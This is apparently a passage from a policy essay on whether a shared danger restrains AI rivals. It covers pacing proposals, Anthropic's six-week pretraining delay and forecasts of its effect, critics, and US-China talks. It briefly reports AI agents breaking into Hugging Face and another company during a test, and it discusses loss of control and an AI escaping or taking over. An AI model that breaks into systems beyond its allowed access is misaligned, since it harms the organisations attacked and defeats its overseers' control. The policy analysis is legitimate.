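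The harm could also come long after release. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing more and more decisions to AI because their competitors have done so, until people can no longer take back control. This process has no single act that resembles a launch and no single builder who is the attacker.

Climate scientists can at least model what a given amount of soot would do, but nobody has a comparable model for *q*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". With the payoffs used above, a leader who puts the chance at 2 percent expects to gain 78 by building alone, and one who puts it at 20 percent expects to lose 120. If several developers can build, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to go first, even if another estimate is better.

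AI researchers can observe working systems every day, which gives them an advantage over those who study nuclear winter. But good behaviour in today's systems may not carry over to much stronger ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that nobody could repeatedly test the later stages of runaway AI research without risking the disaster.

The largest difference is in what success would bring. The best result of a first strike is a disarmed enemy, and the smoke would harm the attacker even if the strike went to plan. An AI that stayed under control could speed up economic growth and cure diseases, and its owner would suffer no catastrophe from misalignment. A leader who is confident of keeping control can therefore accept the whole argument from self-destruction and still want to build. Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power would still apply, but it concerns what the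 government might do to its citizens, not what the AI might do to the government.

The argument that an attacker would destroy itself is in one respect stronger for AI than for nuclear war. Nuclear winter would do less harm to farms in the tropics, and a country can store grain to prepare for it, but neither location nor stockpiles would protect the builder of a misaligned superintelligence that took over the world.

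AI has also been compared to nuclear winter for a reason separate from whether the country that builds it would harm itself. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today’s AI Threat*, which a Stanford research centre reposted, makes the comparison because both would disrupt many connected systems in uncertain ways. Its examples are disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, and it warns against thinking of AI as a single sudden catastrophe.

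A closer nuclear precedent may be the first atomic test, in July 1945. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which would have killed everyone, including the builders, before they had used the weapon. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The scientists calculated that the risk was lower and went ahead. To apply Compton's limit, AI developers would first need a way to calculate *q*.

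## Does a shared danger lead AI rivals to hold back?

According to the RAND model, fear of a shared catastrophe can deter rivals from starting an AI race but gives them much less reason to leave one. The leading American developers are already racing, and most have called for a slower pace since July 2026. Their actions since then are a rough test of the model.

### The calls to slow down

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, for use "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,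 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to a government because competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. One signatory commented that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. Its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A week before the employees' letter, OpenAI had revealed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also broken into at least one other company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. So one developer did stop on its own, but only after an accident nobody could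 dispute.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with five parts:

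- Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- The government could block the training or release of models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

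The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei still rejects a pause in AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a shorter proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Reece (2026) observes in *Today's AI safety posts* that Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how much smarter than people it becomes.

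### What a six-week delay achieves

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better ones.

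*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 42-day delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research, and assumed that only the pretraining run would wait. Anthropic's researchers would keep running experiments and improving their methods, with help from the models they already had. A run that started in January could therefore use better methods than one that started in November, and the company would make up nearly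 all of the lost time.

Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The model's forecasts are also very uncertain, but if the true delay were ten times as long, it would still be only three or four weeks. The group's estimates for the waiting periods are larger:

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every improved model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
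| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Waiting periods gain more time because they apply to each new AI model in turn, but researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would therefore postpone superintelligence by only about four months. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

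The two-to-three-day figure is small mainly because Anthropic's own research continues, so it is often a poor guide to how rivals affect a pause. Rivals would limit how long a complete stop could delay dangerous AI. Suppose Anthropic ended all its research and its closest rival was two months behind. If the rival continued at the same speed, dangerous AI would arrive at most two months later, however long Anthropic waited, and the rival would have it first. If every American company stopped, Amodei's figures suggest that Chinese developers would usually catch up within a year.

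However, Anthropic delayed the run mainly to work on security and alignment, not to gain time. Six weeks of that work could make the next model less dangerous even if it arrived almost on schedule. Nobody has published an estimate of how much less dangerous, so the forecast leaves out what may be the delay's main benefit.

Outsiders also cannot easily check whether the delay is real. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Independent evaluators inside the company could settle the question more reliably.

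A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, arguing that stopping is a bad bet if things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and only 60 percent when a rival does. This argument is another example of Tan's "saviour premium".

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a way to test whether rivals would follow a company that paused. The company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else paused. It would risk only the ground it lost during the trial. Irving admits that the company would have to judge its rivals' response from ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely act on. Still, the proposal addresses the main weakness of stopping alone, which is that a pause only uses up the company's lead unless it changes what rivals do.

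Lifland would apply a similar idea to countries. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. The United States should therefore pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

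Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85.

### The critics

According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He meant that Anthropic was trying to shape regulation for its own benefit. The charge is worth considering because Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and a company with that much money can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a start-up.

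Other parts of the plan fit the charge less well. A waiting period most restricts the company with the strongest new model, which has recently been Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company seeking a lenient law would probably ask for the opposite.

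Sacks said in September that the companies were free to slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability can work well when a faulty product injures a few customers, but it gives much less protection against a catastrophe larger than the company could pay for, and none if the courts do not survive it.

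Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts Amodei but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous and thinks this is why the industry should not police itself.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February.

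Anthropic had promised to hold back alone in some circumstances, but withdrew that promise while competition was intense. The delay it announced 12 days after the statement is a step toward restraint, though a much smaller one than a commitment to stop.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question how both sides describe the race. They accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep growing quickly. They also take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect AI's effects to depend mostly on how quickly people and organisations adapt.

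If they are right, the first country to build a more capable system would gain less than supporters of racing expect, because it would still need years to put the system to use. That would weaken both the case for taking risks to win and the comparison with a self-destructive strike, since the comparison assumes that one developer could cause a sudden catastrophe. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Like storing grain against nuclear winter, this is useful whether or not a rival cooperates, though resilience would help less against a system that could defeat any army.

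### What Washington and Beijing said

The United States and China discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the September meeting, the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel, which he calls a hotline. It also appears in a White House fact sheet.

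The November meeting in Shenzhen produced less in writing. Trump said afterwards that the two countries had agreed they needed some "joint guardrails", but did not say what these would be. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

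None of this commits either country to slow down. A hotline could help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in the other country, so at least some officials seem to have considered that danger. But a hotline requires little of either country and restricts nobody's research. Bessent's rule concerns what armies let AI decide, so it would not have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test.

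The American government has mostly treated loss of control of AI as a problem for the companies. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes Trump's approach in September as "all gas, no brakes". Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Amodei, however, says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. China comes closer to naming the danger in its phrase about human control, but the phrase does not specify what China would give up to avoid it. Neither government has publicly limited its most advanced AI for fear of losing control of it.

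### Uncertainty and the appearance of fear

In 1985, Weinberger used uncertainty about the smoke to justify leaving nuclear policy unchanged. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* could not predict how much automated research would speed up AI, but they saw that uncertainty as a reason for governments to prepare.

Amodei's position is closer to Weinberger's than his warnings suggest. He believes developers can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so work continues until someone shows that the danger is too great. Lifland would stop work first and resume only once developers knew with high confidence how to build such systems safely. Scientists who debated nuclear winter disagreed about the burden of proof in much the same way.

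In the 1980s, outside scientists warned of nuclear winter, and the officials who controlled the weapons doubted them. Many of the warnings about AI in 2026, however, come from the companies that would have to slow down.

These companies can gain from appearing afraid, whereas a nuclear power that visibly feared nuclear winter would have weakened its own threats. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day he announced the delay, ABC News reports, although one day's price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Sacks is in effect charging that the fear is useful to Anthropic, which can be true even if the fear is sincere.

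The effect of a government showing fear depends on what its rival wants. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, showing fear reassures the rival, which has no reason to race against a country that has stopped. If the rival would rather win alone than stop together, showing fear encourages it to race. American leaders who think China would rather win alone therefore have a reason to sound unworried whatever they believe, and Chinese leaders may reason the same way about the United States.

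Public statements are therefore weak evidence of what either government fears. China can endorse human control of AI while giving up little, as the Soviet Union could when it endorsed the theory of nuclear winter. Evaluators with access to both countries' developers would provide better evidence because they could see whether a training run had stopped, but the autumn talks produced no agreement to admit them.
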